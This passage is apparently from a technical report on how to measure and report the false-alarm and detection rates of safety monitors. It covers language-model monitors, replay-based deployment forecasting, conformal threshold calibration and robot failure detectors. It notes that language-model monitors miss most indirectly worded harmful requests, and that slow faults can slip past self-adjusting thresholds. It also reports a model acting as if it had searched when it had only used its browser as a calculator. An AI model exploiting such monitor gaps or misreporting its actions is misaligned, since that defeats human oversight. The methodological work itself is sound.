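The false-positive rate of a language-model monitor can change greatly with the mix of harmless requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained several new versions of the open monitor Qwen3Guard. Karne set each version's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts. These were ordinary WildChat prompts, both as written and reworded more indirectly, and prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

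| Version of the monitor | Ordinary prompts | The same prompts, worded indirectly | Harmless prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Trained on harmful requests as collected | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Trained on harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

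Karne attributes the high rates to gaps in the training data. Alarming words appeared only in requests labelled unsafe, so the monitor learned to treat them as a sign of danger. When indirect wording also appeared only in unsafe requests, the monitor learned to treat it as a sign of danger too. Adding harmless requests with indirect wording to the training data largely fixed this second problem.

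A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would prefer the version trained on harmful requests as collected, because its false-positive rate is 0.6% and the original's is 1.4%. This could be the wrong choice for a programmers' help desk, where people often ask how to kill processes. If such questions set off the monitor as often as the XSTest prompts do, the original has the lower false-positive rate once they make up about 6% of harmless traffic. At 30%, the retrained version would flag 4.5% of harmless requests and the original 1.1%. Real questions of this kind may be easier for the monitor than the XSTest prompts, which researchers chose to be misleading, so the true difference could be smaller.

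Detection rates also depend on the mix of requests. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The language model Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones. Llama Guard 3, another open monitor, flagged 94% of the blunt requests but only 15% of the indirect ones, and 4% of the 340 indirect requests that the model answered. The best monitor of its type in the study flagged 55% of those 340. A test made up of blunt requests would give all these monitors high detection rates, mostly for requests that the model would have refused anyway.

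### A good average with a bad subgroup

A monitor's rate of missed failures or false alarms can hold on average and still be far too high for a recognisable group of cases. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that analyses video of gallbladder removals. Before the surgeon places the first clip, the software either confirms that the anatomy is properly exposed or prompts the surgeon to check again. A false confirmation corresponds to a missed failure because it could contribute to an injury.

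Xiang and colleagues used 700 videos to set a threshold at which the software should falsely confirm 10% of inadequate views on average. They then tested it once on 300 other videos from 18 countries, where it falsely confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views (10.5%), close to the target. But the error rate was higher for the 39 inadequate views that one of three expert raters had accepted. The software falsely confirmed 8 of these (21%), compared with 17 of the other 199 (9%). The 21% is uncertain because it is based on only 39 cases, and its 95% interval runs from 9% to 37%.

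The overall rate of false confirmations therefore depends on what share of a hospital's inadequate views are disputed. At these rates, a hospital where half were disputed would have a false confirmation rate of about 15%. The disputed share was 27% in the first set of videos and 16% in the second.

Unfamiliar equipment mattered less than the averaging of disputed and clear cases, which was the main problem. Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on the 700 videos, each time leaving out one equipment vendor or one country. In the groups left out, the software falsely confirmed about 21% of disputed cases, the same as when those groups were included. For one vendor, a second version of the software falsely confirmed 12 of 32, but this was one of several groups, and chance may explain part of the result.

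Xiang and colleagues propose a stricter threshold that keeps the error rate below 10% in every named group as well as overall. On the test videos, it reduced false confirmations of disputed cases from 8 to 2, but it also reduced the share of adequate views confirmed in time from 35% to 10%. Each named group also needs at least 22 cases of its own, even with no errors, to show a rate below 10% with 90% confidence. Xiang and colleagues add that this protection applies to the population of vendors and countries in their data, not to every future hospital.

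### When the harmless cases are deliberately misleading

The opposite mistake is to take a false-positive rate from deliberately difficult cases and treat it as the rate in ordinary use. In September 2026 Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, released the Deception Benchmark, whose results could be misread this way. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes the benchmark, which tests whether AI models can tell code with a real security flaw from code that only looks dangerous. In one kind of safe example, a program passes a user's input to a database, which often allows an attack, but handles the input in a way that makes the attack impossible.

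Given a simple instruction, the 12 models AWS tested flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe examples. Asking them to prove that an attack would work reduced the false alarms but led them to miss more real flaws. GPT-5.4's false-positive rate, for example, fell from 81% to 10%, while the share of flaws it missed rose from 1.5% to 34%.

AWS generated the examples, tried them on leading models and discarded those that the models easily got right, so these rates don't apply to ordinary code. The safe code in a company's files hasn't been selected this way, and most of it may not look dangerous at all. If one safe piece of code in 100 were as misleading as those in the benchmark, a model that flagged 90% of such pieces would have a false-positive rate of 0.9% from them alone, plus any false positives among the other 99, which the benchmark doesn't test.

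AWS also reports that only 52% to 71% of the models' alarms were correct under the simple instruction. That share depends on how common real flaws are, and about half of the benchmark's examples contain one. AWS regards false-positive and missed-flaw rates below 10% as the minimum standard for production use, but a model could fail that standard on this benchmark and still meet it on a company's own code. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* points out that the results also do not describe complete security products, because the models had to answer in one step and without tools. AWS built the benchmark to compare how well models judge misleading code, and it is better suited to that use.

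### Drawing trials from real use

Engineers have long tried to match the test distribution to the deployment distribution using an operational profile, which lists the kinds of situations a system will meet and how often each occurs. They can then follow Rushby's rule and test each kind in proportion to its frequency. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a limit on the probability of failure for systems whose actual profile differs from the one used in testing.

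Suppose 70% of drives take place on dry days, 20% in rain and 10% at night, and testers run 70, 20 and 10 such drives without a false alarm. The upper limit on the false alarm rate for the whole mix is 3.6%. The manufacturer then starts selling the car in a wetter region, where 50% of drives are on dry days, 40% in rain and 10% at night. The worst case that the test allows is now a monitor that raises false alarms only in rain, in 16.8% of rainy drives, which is the upper limit after 20 rainy drives without a false alarm. The limit for the new region is 40% of that, or 6.7%. The testers can calculate this without new trials, but only because they recorded the weather in each drive and know how often it rains in the new region.

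Often nobody knows the profile this well. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers had no way to measure how demanding an environment was, so they could not use test results from one environment to predict reliability in another. They had more success predicting reliability when the test cases were statistically representative of actual use, and some industry predictions made this way later proved correct.

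The most direct way to get a representative sample is to run the monitor in live traffic with its alarm disconnected from the brakes. Reviewers can then measure the false alarm rate by checking only the alarms. If the monitor raises five alarms in 3,000 drives, they watch five recordings. To measure the detection rate, they would also have to search the drives without alarms for failures that the monitor missed.

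The fleet in the earlier example could supply 30,000 drives in under four hours, but the same number spread over a year would cover much more varied weather and traffic. Silent running also cannot show how people respond to a working alarm. A chatbot user may rephrase a blocked request, and the monitor then receives requests that it would never have received while running silently.

Before release, developers may have no live traffic and have to rely on simulation for a first impression. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank simulates conversations to test the AI agents that serve its customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and these tests have exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. But tools that store or change data return invented answers in the simulation, so it cannot reveal delays or side effects in the bank's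 real systems. Nubank uses simulation to reject bad versions and bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI uses a method between simulation and live use, called Deployment Simulation, to estimate how often a new language model will misbehave after release. Developers could also test a monitor on the simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unknown kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

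The researchers tested the simulation on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the results from real use, although the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the release. Across releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

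For some kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with a more traditional test, a collection of real prompts that had caused trouble before. In these cases, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. These results suggest that difficult prompts, though useful for finding failures, are a poor guide to how often failures will occur in ordinary use.

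Forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate, usually within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, they were on average no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. In 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption.

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It concerned how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the computing environments in the simulation and in real use, and they have since corrected the one they suspect was mainly responsible. If the environments had been identical, the change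 in what users were asking would have caused an error of at most about 2.5 times. Allowing for a threefold difference would have covered that error, but not the 21-fold one.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for AI agents, which may read files and call other programs hundreds of times in one task. Testers cannot let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the responses the agent would get from its tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing,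 compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources. This is good evidence that the simulation was realistic, although a more capable judge might still find a difference.

Outside researchers, who cannot use a company's private conversations, can replay public conversations from real users instead. WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still informative, but forecasts based on them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

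Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what users will do with abilities that the older model lacked. Real use keeps changing even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may have caused some of this. A sample of real traffic therefore goes out of date, which is one reason some developers use alarm thresholds that adapt to drift.

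## Can the alarm threshold be set to guarantee few false alarms?

Testers usually measure the false-positive rate of a monitor whose threshold is already set. Developers can also choose the rate they want first, then use data from normal runs to set the alarm threshold. The usual method is conformal calibration, which relies only on how the scores rank.

For this, the monitor must produce a score, not just an alarm or silence. Yang and Wang's rule could supply a score for each drive, such as the largest share of frames in which the detector was unsure of a pedestrian in the cone. Conformal calibration would replace their hand-tuned 10% limit with one computed from normal drives.

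### Setting the threshold by rank

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n runs in which nothing was wrong. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the monitor on each and record the highest score it reaches during the run.
3. Sort the n recorded scores.
4. Pick a rank k, counted from the top, and use the k-th highest score as the threshold. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold.

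Developers record the highest score because a single check above the threshold is enough for an alarm.

Suppose a developer uses the highest score from 100 calibration runs as the threshold. The next normal run comes from the same source as those 100, so its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 101. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks highest, which has a probability of 1/101, or 0.99%. Tied scores can only lower this probability. If the developer uses the k-th highest score as the threshold instead, the same argument gives k/101.

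The argument needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 101 runs were equally probable in any order. Independent runs from the same distribution satisfy it. The scores can have any distribution and can even be poor indicators of failure.

For a target of 5%, the developer can set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 scores, which gives a false-alarm probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. The lowest target that n runs can support is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 5% requires at least 19 runs and a target of 1% requires 99. Using n + 1 instead of n matters in small samples. With 20 runs, the ordinary 95th percentile is the second-highest score, and a new run has a 2/21, or 9.5%, chance of exceeding it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots, uses the ordinary percentile and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

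### An average over calibration sets

The 0.99% figure and the earlier limit of 2.95% for 100 clean trials are both correct, but they measure different things. They seem to conflict because a monitor whose threshold is the highest of 100 scores necessarily raises no false alarm in those 100 runs.

If 1,000 developers each collected their own 100 runs and used the highest score as the threshold, their false-positive rates would average about 0.99%. Some would happen to collect a run with an unusually high score, and their monitors would almost never raise a false alarm. Others would collect only unremarkable runs and set the threshold too low.

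But each developer has only one threshold. Its false-positive rate is above some value u only if none of the 100 calibration runs scored in the top fraction u of normal runs, which has probability (1 − u)^100, the same formula as for a clean test. About 50 of the 1,000 developers therefore have a rate above 2.95%, and about 370 have one above 1%. A developer can't tell from its own calibration data whether its threshold is one of these.

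Tuning a monitor on the runs that testers later count normally invalidates the interval. The limit still holds here because the developer adjusts only the threshold, by a rule fixed in advance, and the calculation allows for that. If the developer also used the 100 runs to decide what the score should measure, the limit would no longer hold.

| Threshold, from 100 normal runs | Average false-positive rate | Limit for a single calibration set, at 95% confidence |
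|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.99% | 2.95% |
| Second-highest score | 1.98% | 4.66% |
| Fifth-highest score | 4.95% | 8.92% |

A developer who wants an average false-alarm rate below 5% can use the fifth-highest score as the threshold. One who wants to be 95% confident that this particular monitor stays below 5% has to use the second-highest. The rank for this stricter guarantee can be chosen with the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) credits to Tong and colleagues. For a limit of 5%, the stricter guarantee requires at least 59 normal runs instead of 19.

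### Why a fixed monitor needs the binomial bound

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that it is a mistake to use conformal prediction, the theory behind this calibration, to certify an existing monitor, even though the formulas agree. The theorem they examine, due to Vladimir Vovk, yields (1 − u)^100 for the highest of 100 scores and a sum of binomial terms for lower ranks. It concerns a prediction that changes with the calibration data, such as a threshold that rises when the calibration runs score high, whereas a monitor that gives only an alarm or silence has no threshold to adjust.

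Suppose such a monitor has a true false-positive rate of 5% and happens to get through 100 runs without a false alarm. The chance of a false alarm on the next run is still 5%, not the 1/101 or less that the rank argument might seem to imply. The 1/101 limit applies to the probability that the first 100 runs are all clean *and* the next one is not. For this monitor that probability is only 0.03%, because the monitor so rarely gets through 100 clean runs.

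Coppola and Mazo demonstrate the problem with two trials of a system, each of which is either safe or unsafe. The conformal method predicts "safe" if at least one trial was safe. If both were unsafe, it predicts "safe or unsafe", which cannot be wrong. When the true failure rate is above the level under test, the method achieves its stated confidence only through these empty predictions. They identify three papers that rely on this reasoning, all on the safety of control systems and other autonomous systems. They recommend traditional binomial intervals, such as Clopper-Pearson, instead.

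The disagreement is more about interpretation than arithmetic. Testers get a valid limit if they fix the rate and the permitted number of failures in advance, and claim nothing if they see more failures than that, but this is an ordinary binomial test under another name. Yang and Wang's monitor already had a fixed rule when they counted, so the binomial interval is the right one to use, and the lower figure of 1/101 cannot be claimed.

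### Thirty dangerous examples

Ranking can also limit missed failures if developers calibrate on dangerous situations instead of normal ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that 30 dangerous examples are enough to set up a warning system with a provable miss rate of 5%.

Their system scores how safe a situation looks, for instance by the predicted distance to the nearest car, and warns the driver when the score is too low. With 30 examples and a target of 5%, it stays silent only if a new situation looks safer than all 30. If the new situation is dangerous, the system stays silent with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. The minimum number of examples is again 19, but Luo and colleagues found that about 30 give better results. With too few, the system warns almost constantly. Luo and colleagues prove that with 10 examples,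 any system of this type that guarantees a 5% miss rate must give false alarms in at least 45% of safe situations.

The guarantee covers one new dangerous situation, averaged over all the sets of 30 examples the developers could have collected. The finished system may still miss more than 5% of dangerous situations. The probability of this is 0.95^30, or 21%, and the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 9.5%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that catching all 30 examples could not prove, with high confidence, that a fixed system misses fewer than 5%, and that their guarantee is of a different type.

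They consider it suitable for individual drivers, most of whom will never be in more than one collision. They consider it less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because misses may be correlated. The company's cars also all use the same threshold, so if the 30 examples were unrepresentative, the whole fleet misses too many dangerous situations.

The method also saves less data than Luo and colleagues suggest. They compare it with a general statistical inequality that would require about 600 examples to show a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The exact binomial calculation needs only 59, if the developers set the threshold so that the system catches all of them. Conformal calibration reduces the minimum from 59 to 19, but its guarantee is weaker.

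In experiments, the average miss rates were close to their targets. On simulated robot grasps, a 5% target gave a 5% miss rate and false alarms in 11% of good grasps, while a 10% target gave a 10% miss rate and false alarms in 4%. These figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the data, so they test only the average guarantee. Miss rates varied widely between divisions. On driving data with a 4% target, their variance was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues call such variances very low, but this standard deviation is larger than the target. The small test sets probably account for part of the spread.

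They also replaced the grasping score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, because the system now raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of good grasps. If a monitor calibrated on normal runs had a random score, it would still keep its false alarms to 5%, but it would detect only about 5% of failures.

### What calibrated robot monitors achieved

Robotics researchers have widely adopted the method because successful runs are easier to collect than failures. Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), describes STAC, a monitor for robots that learn from human demonstrations. Such a robot plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC adds up the disagreement between the overlapping parts during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the threshold.

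Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 successful runs for a task with a real robot, so the target was a false alarm in at most 5% of successful runs.

| Task | Calibration runs | False alarms in successful runs | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulated) | 50 | 6% | 99% |
| Covering an object (simulated) | 50 | 7% | 12% |
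| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

False-alarm rates of 6% and 7% are compatible with an average of 5%, because the rate for a single calibration set can easily exceed the average. For the chair, 10 runs are too few to guarantee an average of 5%. Even if the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, the rank argument only guarantees an average of at most 1/11, or 9.1%.

The detection rates differ far more, and the calibration places no limit on them. When the robot failed to close the box, its movements were usually erratic, which is what STAC measures. In the covering task, it smoothly and consistently put the cover in the wrong place. Agia acknowledges that the method offers no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would also require calibration data from failed runs.

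To catch the consistent failures, Agia added a vision-language model that analyzes video of the robot, and let either monitor raise the alarm. In the covering task, this raised detection from 12% to 88% and false alarms from 7% to 11%. The 5% target applied only to STAC, so the combined system has no guarantee on false alarms either. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does use failed runs. It applies exact binomial tests to failures and successes separately, so it can certify both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures flagged in time.

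Some researchers calibrate with the fewest runs that the formula permits. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task for a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The guarantee on the average rate holds, but any one of these thresholds has a 38% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and the upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is 14.6%.

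The guarantee also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. In Agia's box experiment, three alternatives to STAC compared the robot's observations with those from the calibration runs. They raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes, but in every successful run with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. STAC's rate rose only from 6% to 7%, although it was calibrated the same way.

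Developers can rarely rule out such differences. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates the threshold on tasks the robot knows and applies it to new tasks, where it says the assumption holds only approximately. It supports this by observing that the scores of successful runs look similar on both. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot can all make the actual false-alarm rate differ from the calibrated one.

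### A choice of guarantee for language models

Schirmer and colleagues calibrated their language-model monitor in both ways, for an average guarantee and for one that holds with high probability. For the average, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies:

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of safe texts in the calibration set. With 100 safe texts and a target of 5%, the threshold is allowed to cause up to four false alarms among them, so it is set at the fifth most suspicious score. For the stronger guarantee, they compute an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at each possible threshold and choose the most sensitive threshold whose bound is within the target. They used a more cautious bound than the exact binomial one, which would permit one false alarm in 100 at 95% confidence.

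Both versions kept false alarms within their targets on two language models' solutions to mathematics problems and on two collections of harmful requests and conversations. The version with the average guarantee detected more wrong solutions because its threshold is more sensitive. One version of a more complicated rival method exceeded its 5% and 10% targets on one of the two models.

The share of wrong solutions the monitors caught depended on how the score was produced. When a separate model judged each step of a solution, they caught more than 90% of wrong solutions at a false-alarm target of about 30%. When the score was the first model's confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, they caught about half at the same target. A developer who reported only that the monitor met its false-alarm target would make these two versions look equally good.

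### Single windows or whole histories

The rank argument applies to whatever unit the developer ranks, and choosing the wrong unit can break the guarantee even if the equipment and conditions stay the same. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor checks predictions of how many more operating cycles a machine will last, a number that cannot rise and cannot fall by more than one per cycle. If a new prediction differs too much from the recent ones the monitor accepted, it refers the decision to a person.

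Each prediction uses a window of 30 cycles of sensor data. Arunkumar and colleagues wanted the monitor to refer at most 5% of windows when nobody was tampering with the data. A version with a memory of five predictions referred 14.0% of the windows from 100 simulated jet engines when they calibrated on single windows, and 3.4% when they calibrated on the whole history of each engine.

Calibration on single windows failed for two reasons. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable. The monitor's decisions also affect its later scores, because it leaves rejected predictions out of its memory. If a rejected prediction had changed for a good reason, the monitor compares the next ones with outdated values and may reject them too. These runs of false alarms never occurred during this calibration, because the monitor had accepted every prediction. In use,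 it referred at least a third of all windows for the worst-affected tenth of the engines.

Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated on whole histories by running the complete monitor on each engine from beginning to end, as in use, and recording the share of windows it referred. They loosened the thresholds until the average share, with a small correction for the number of engines, was below 5%. They used half the engines to set the thresholds for the other half. The five-prediction version needed thresholds 40% to 44% wider. A version with a memory of 30 predictions had met the target even with single-window calibration, referring 2.7% of windows, but that calibration did not guarantee it would.

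The guarantee holds on average across engines as well as calibration sets. With the wider thresholds, the five-prediction version still referred more than 8% of windows for about one engine in ten. Each engine has about 100 windows, so the overall rate of 3.4% means an average of three or four false alarms per engine.

Arunkumar and colleagues also simulated fleets with different patterns of wear. When the calibration engines and the later engines came from the same kind of fleet, the average false-alarm share was between 2.1% and 3.4%. One repetition reached 5.5%, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average. When they calibrated on one kind of fleet and used the monitor on another, the guarantee no longer applied. The average was still only 4.0%, but one repetition reached 6.1%.

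Wider thresholds also let more tampering through. In one simulated fleet, the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could trigger needless maintenance without detection rose from 7.6% to 12.3%. The method needs 99 engines for a 1% false-alarm target, but each half had only 50, so the calibration produced an infinite threshold and the monitor could never raise an alarm.

### Thresholds that keep adjusting

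If conditions change after calibration, developers can let the monitor adjust its own threshold. After every alarm the threshold rises a little, and after every check without an alarm it falls by a smaller amount. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the standard rule:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (a − α)

Here a is 1 if the monitor has just raised an alarm and 0 if it has not, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a silent check lowers it by 0.005, so one alarm in every ten checks leaves the threshold where it started.

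Adding up these changes over T checks gives:

alarm rate = α + (final threshold − initial threshold) ÷ (η × T)

If the threshold stays within some range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the alarm rate approaches 10%. This holds for any sequence of scores, exchangeable or not, whether or not anything is wrong. Atarmla compares the result to a balanced ledger, which does not prove that nothing was stolen. The rule controls the total rate of real and false alarms together, because it gets no feedback on which alarms were real.

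A sudden, permanent fault therefore causes only a limited number of extra alarms. If it raises the score by δ, the total is δ/η, to within one alarm. In Atarmla's simulations, a fault of one standard deviation of the normal noise caused exactly 20 extra alarms. By then the threshold had risen as much as the score, and the alarm rate returned to 10% with the fault still present.

A slow fault, such as dirt building up on a car's camera lens over several weeks, is harder to notice than a sudden one. If the score rises by c at every check, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, however large the fault becomes. A rise of 0.0005 per check gave an alarm rate of 11%. In another simulation, a gradual fault grew to eight standard deviations, but the recent alarm rate never exceeded 14%. A sudden fault half that size briefly pushed it to 26%.

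Operators can run a second detector that watches for small, lasting increases in the alarm rate, but the usual binomial formula overstates how much that rate varies. Constantly adjusting the threshold keeps the rate much steadier than it would be if the trials were independent. Over 800 checks, its standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 under the binomial formula. In 40 simulated runs, a detector that used the correct figure found every drift that added 1.2 percentage points to the alarm rate, while one that used the binomial figure found none. Neither detector raised a false alarm in the runs without a drift.

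No second detector can remove the problem entirely. Suppose a monitor must tolerate seasonal changes that move the score by up to v per day in either direction. A fault that raises the score by 2v per day while the season lowers it by v produces the same readings as a season that raises it by v. Any method that rarely raises an alarm in the harmless case will just as rarely raise one for the fault. Atarmla proves that this applies to every fault that moves the score by up to twice the tolerated speed, however large the fault eventually becomes.

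A threshold that adjusts more slowly absorbs a narrower range of faults, but the monitor then takes longer to settle after a harmless change, such as a new camera. Operators can also record the threshold, which rose with the score in the simulation of the gradual fault. Someone still has to inspect the lens to find out whether dirt or the season moved the threshold.

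## How should false alarms and detection rates be reported together?

A threshold that prevents false alarms usually misses more failures, so a false-positive rate means little without the detection rate. Yang and Wang report zero false alarms in 100 nominal drives and 29 of 31 failures caught in challenging ones, which they take as evidence that a well-tuned monitor can balance false alarms against detection. But they give a confidence interval only for the false-positive rate, although the detection rate is much less certain.

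### The interval for 29 of 31

The monitor flagged 29 of 31 failures, a detection rate of 93.5% with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 78.6% to 99.2%. If the true rate were 78.6%, the monitor would have a 2.5% chance of flagging 29 or more of the 31, and if it were 99.2%, a 2.5% chance of flagging 29 or fewer. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate as low as 0.8% or as high as 21.4%.

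This interval is almost six times as wide as the one for the false-positive rate, partly because it comes from 31 drives instead of 100. Medical studies often have the same imbalance. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which 51 of 220 people have the disease. The test detects 44 of them, and the interval for its detection rate runs from 74.3% to 93.2%. The test is negative for 168 of the 169 healthy people, and the interval for that rate runs from 96.7% to 99.9%.

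The denominator is 31 because the other 69 challenging drives contained no failure to detect. Dividing by all 100 would greatly understate the detection rate, at 29%. Overall accuracy, the share of drives in which the monitor was right, can greatly overstate how well the monitor works. In a fleet with one failure per 1,000 drives, an alarm that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of drives. The FDA discourages relying on a similar overall figure for medical tests because it can be high even when one of the two underlying rates is very low.

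Testers choose how many drives to run, but they learn only afterwards how many failures occurred, so the precision of the detection rate depends on luck. If the detector had failed in just 10 challenging drives, the lower end of the interval would have been 69% even if the monitor had caught all 10. The calculation would still be valid, because it uses only the number of failures that occurred and how many of them the monitor flagged.

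Testers can avoid this by running drives until they have a fixed number of failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects more than 90% of failures, they need 29 failures with no misses, 46 with one miss, or 61 with two. At the failure rate in the challenging scenarios, collecting 61 failures would take about 200 drives. If the detector failed in 1% of nominal drives, it would take about 6,100 drives, which is a good reason to measure detection in difficult conditions.

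### False alarms in difficult conditions

Yang and Wang give no false-alarm count for the 69 challenging drives in which the detector did not fail. Conditions that cause failures can also cause false alarms, as happened in the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues. They added artificial fog, blur and noise to their test images and ran two monitors on them. One compares four properties of each image, such as brightness, with those of the training images and rejects unusual images. The other examines values inside the neural network that finds the runway.

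Converted from shares of all images, the results include these:

| Monitor | Images | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the image | Original test set | 19% | 20% |
| Checks the image | Heavy fog | 94% | 96% |
| Checks the network | Original test set | 8% | 20% |
| Checks the network | Heavy fog | 13% | 27% |
| Checks the network | Heavy noise | 46% | 6% |

On the original images, the image check flagged errors hardly more often than correct results. In the fog, it rejected nearly every image, whether or not the network had found the runway. The FDA points out that a test has no diagnostic value if it is positive equally often in people with and without the disease. By that standard, the image check had almost no value within either set. Reporting its 19% false-positive rate from the original images alongside its 96% detection rate from the foggy ones would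 make it look useful, but the detection rate was high mainly because the check responded to the fog.

Dario and colleagues consider such a high rejection rate acceptable because corrupted images are relatively rare. Rejecting so many images may be a sensible precaution for a landing aircraft, but an airline would need to know the false-positive rate in fog to judge whether it is.

Yang and Wang's false-alarm and detection rates also come from different conditions. The published counts don't rule out that the pedestrian monitor raised an alarm in 64 of the 69 failure-free challenging drives, about the same share as in the drives with a failure. This is very unlikely, especially if the monitor's own rule also decided which drives were free of failure. Yang and Wang have already run the drives, so they could settle the matter by publishing how many of the 69 had an alarm.

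That number also depends on how assessors classify borderline cases. If an assessor decided that the three weak frames of the pedestrian behind the mailbox were not a failure, the detection rate would hardly change, going from 29 of 31 to 28 of 30. But there would be at least one false alarm in 70 challenging drives without a failure.

In medical research, spectrum bias is the error that arises when a study leaves out important kinds of patient. The FDA's example is a study that includes very healthy and severely ill people but omits those in between, who are usually harder to diagnose. Such a study makes the test look better than it will be in use. Drives on clear days are like the very healthy patients, and the 69 missing results would cover many of the harder cases.

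### Detection by cause of failure

The interval of 79% to 99% assumes that future failures will have the same mix of causes as the 31 in the test. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, which the monitor's rule does not cover.

If s is the share of failures with this cause, and the monitor catches all the others, then:

detection rate = 1 − s

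In the test, the share of failures of the kind the monitor misses, s, was 2/31, which gives a detection rate of 93.5%. On real streets, the detection rate would be 80% if s were 20%, and 50% if s were 50%. A rate of 50% is far below the lower end of the interval, even though the monitor and its rule would be the same.

Nobody knows s for real streets. In the test, s depended on what Yang and Wang chose to vary, mainly the weather, the light and the objects that partly hid pedestrians. If they had generated many people standing motionless beside monuments, mislabelling might have been much more common.

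Yang and Wang attribute the two misses to a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor. This distinction helps engineers, who can change the rule instead of looking for a programming error. But Yang and Wang were right to count both as misses, because the monitor raised no alarm when the detector failed to recognise a pedestrian. Their proposed extra rule requires the object's true identity, which is available in a simulator but not on the street, so a monitor in use would need another source, such as a second detector.

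A detection rate is therefore more useful with a count for each cause. Yang and Wang describe one failure caused by glare and one caused by a mailbox, but do not give totals for each cause. Such a breakdown would need more than their 31 failures. If those were spread evenly over four causes, there would be about eight of each, and catching all eight would show only that the detection rate for that cause was at least 63%. Some failures would also have several causes, for example when a pedestrian is half-hidden and there is fog.

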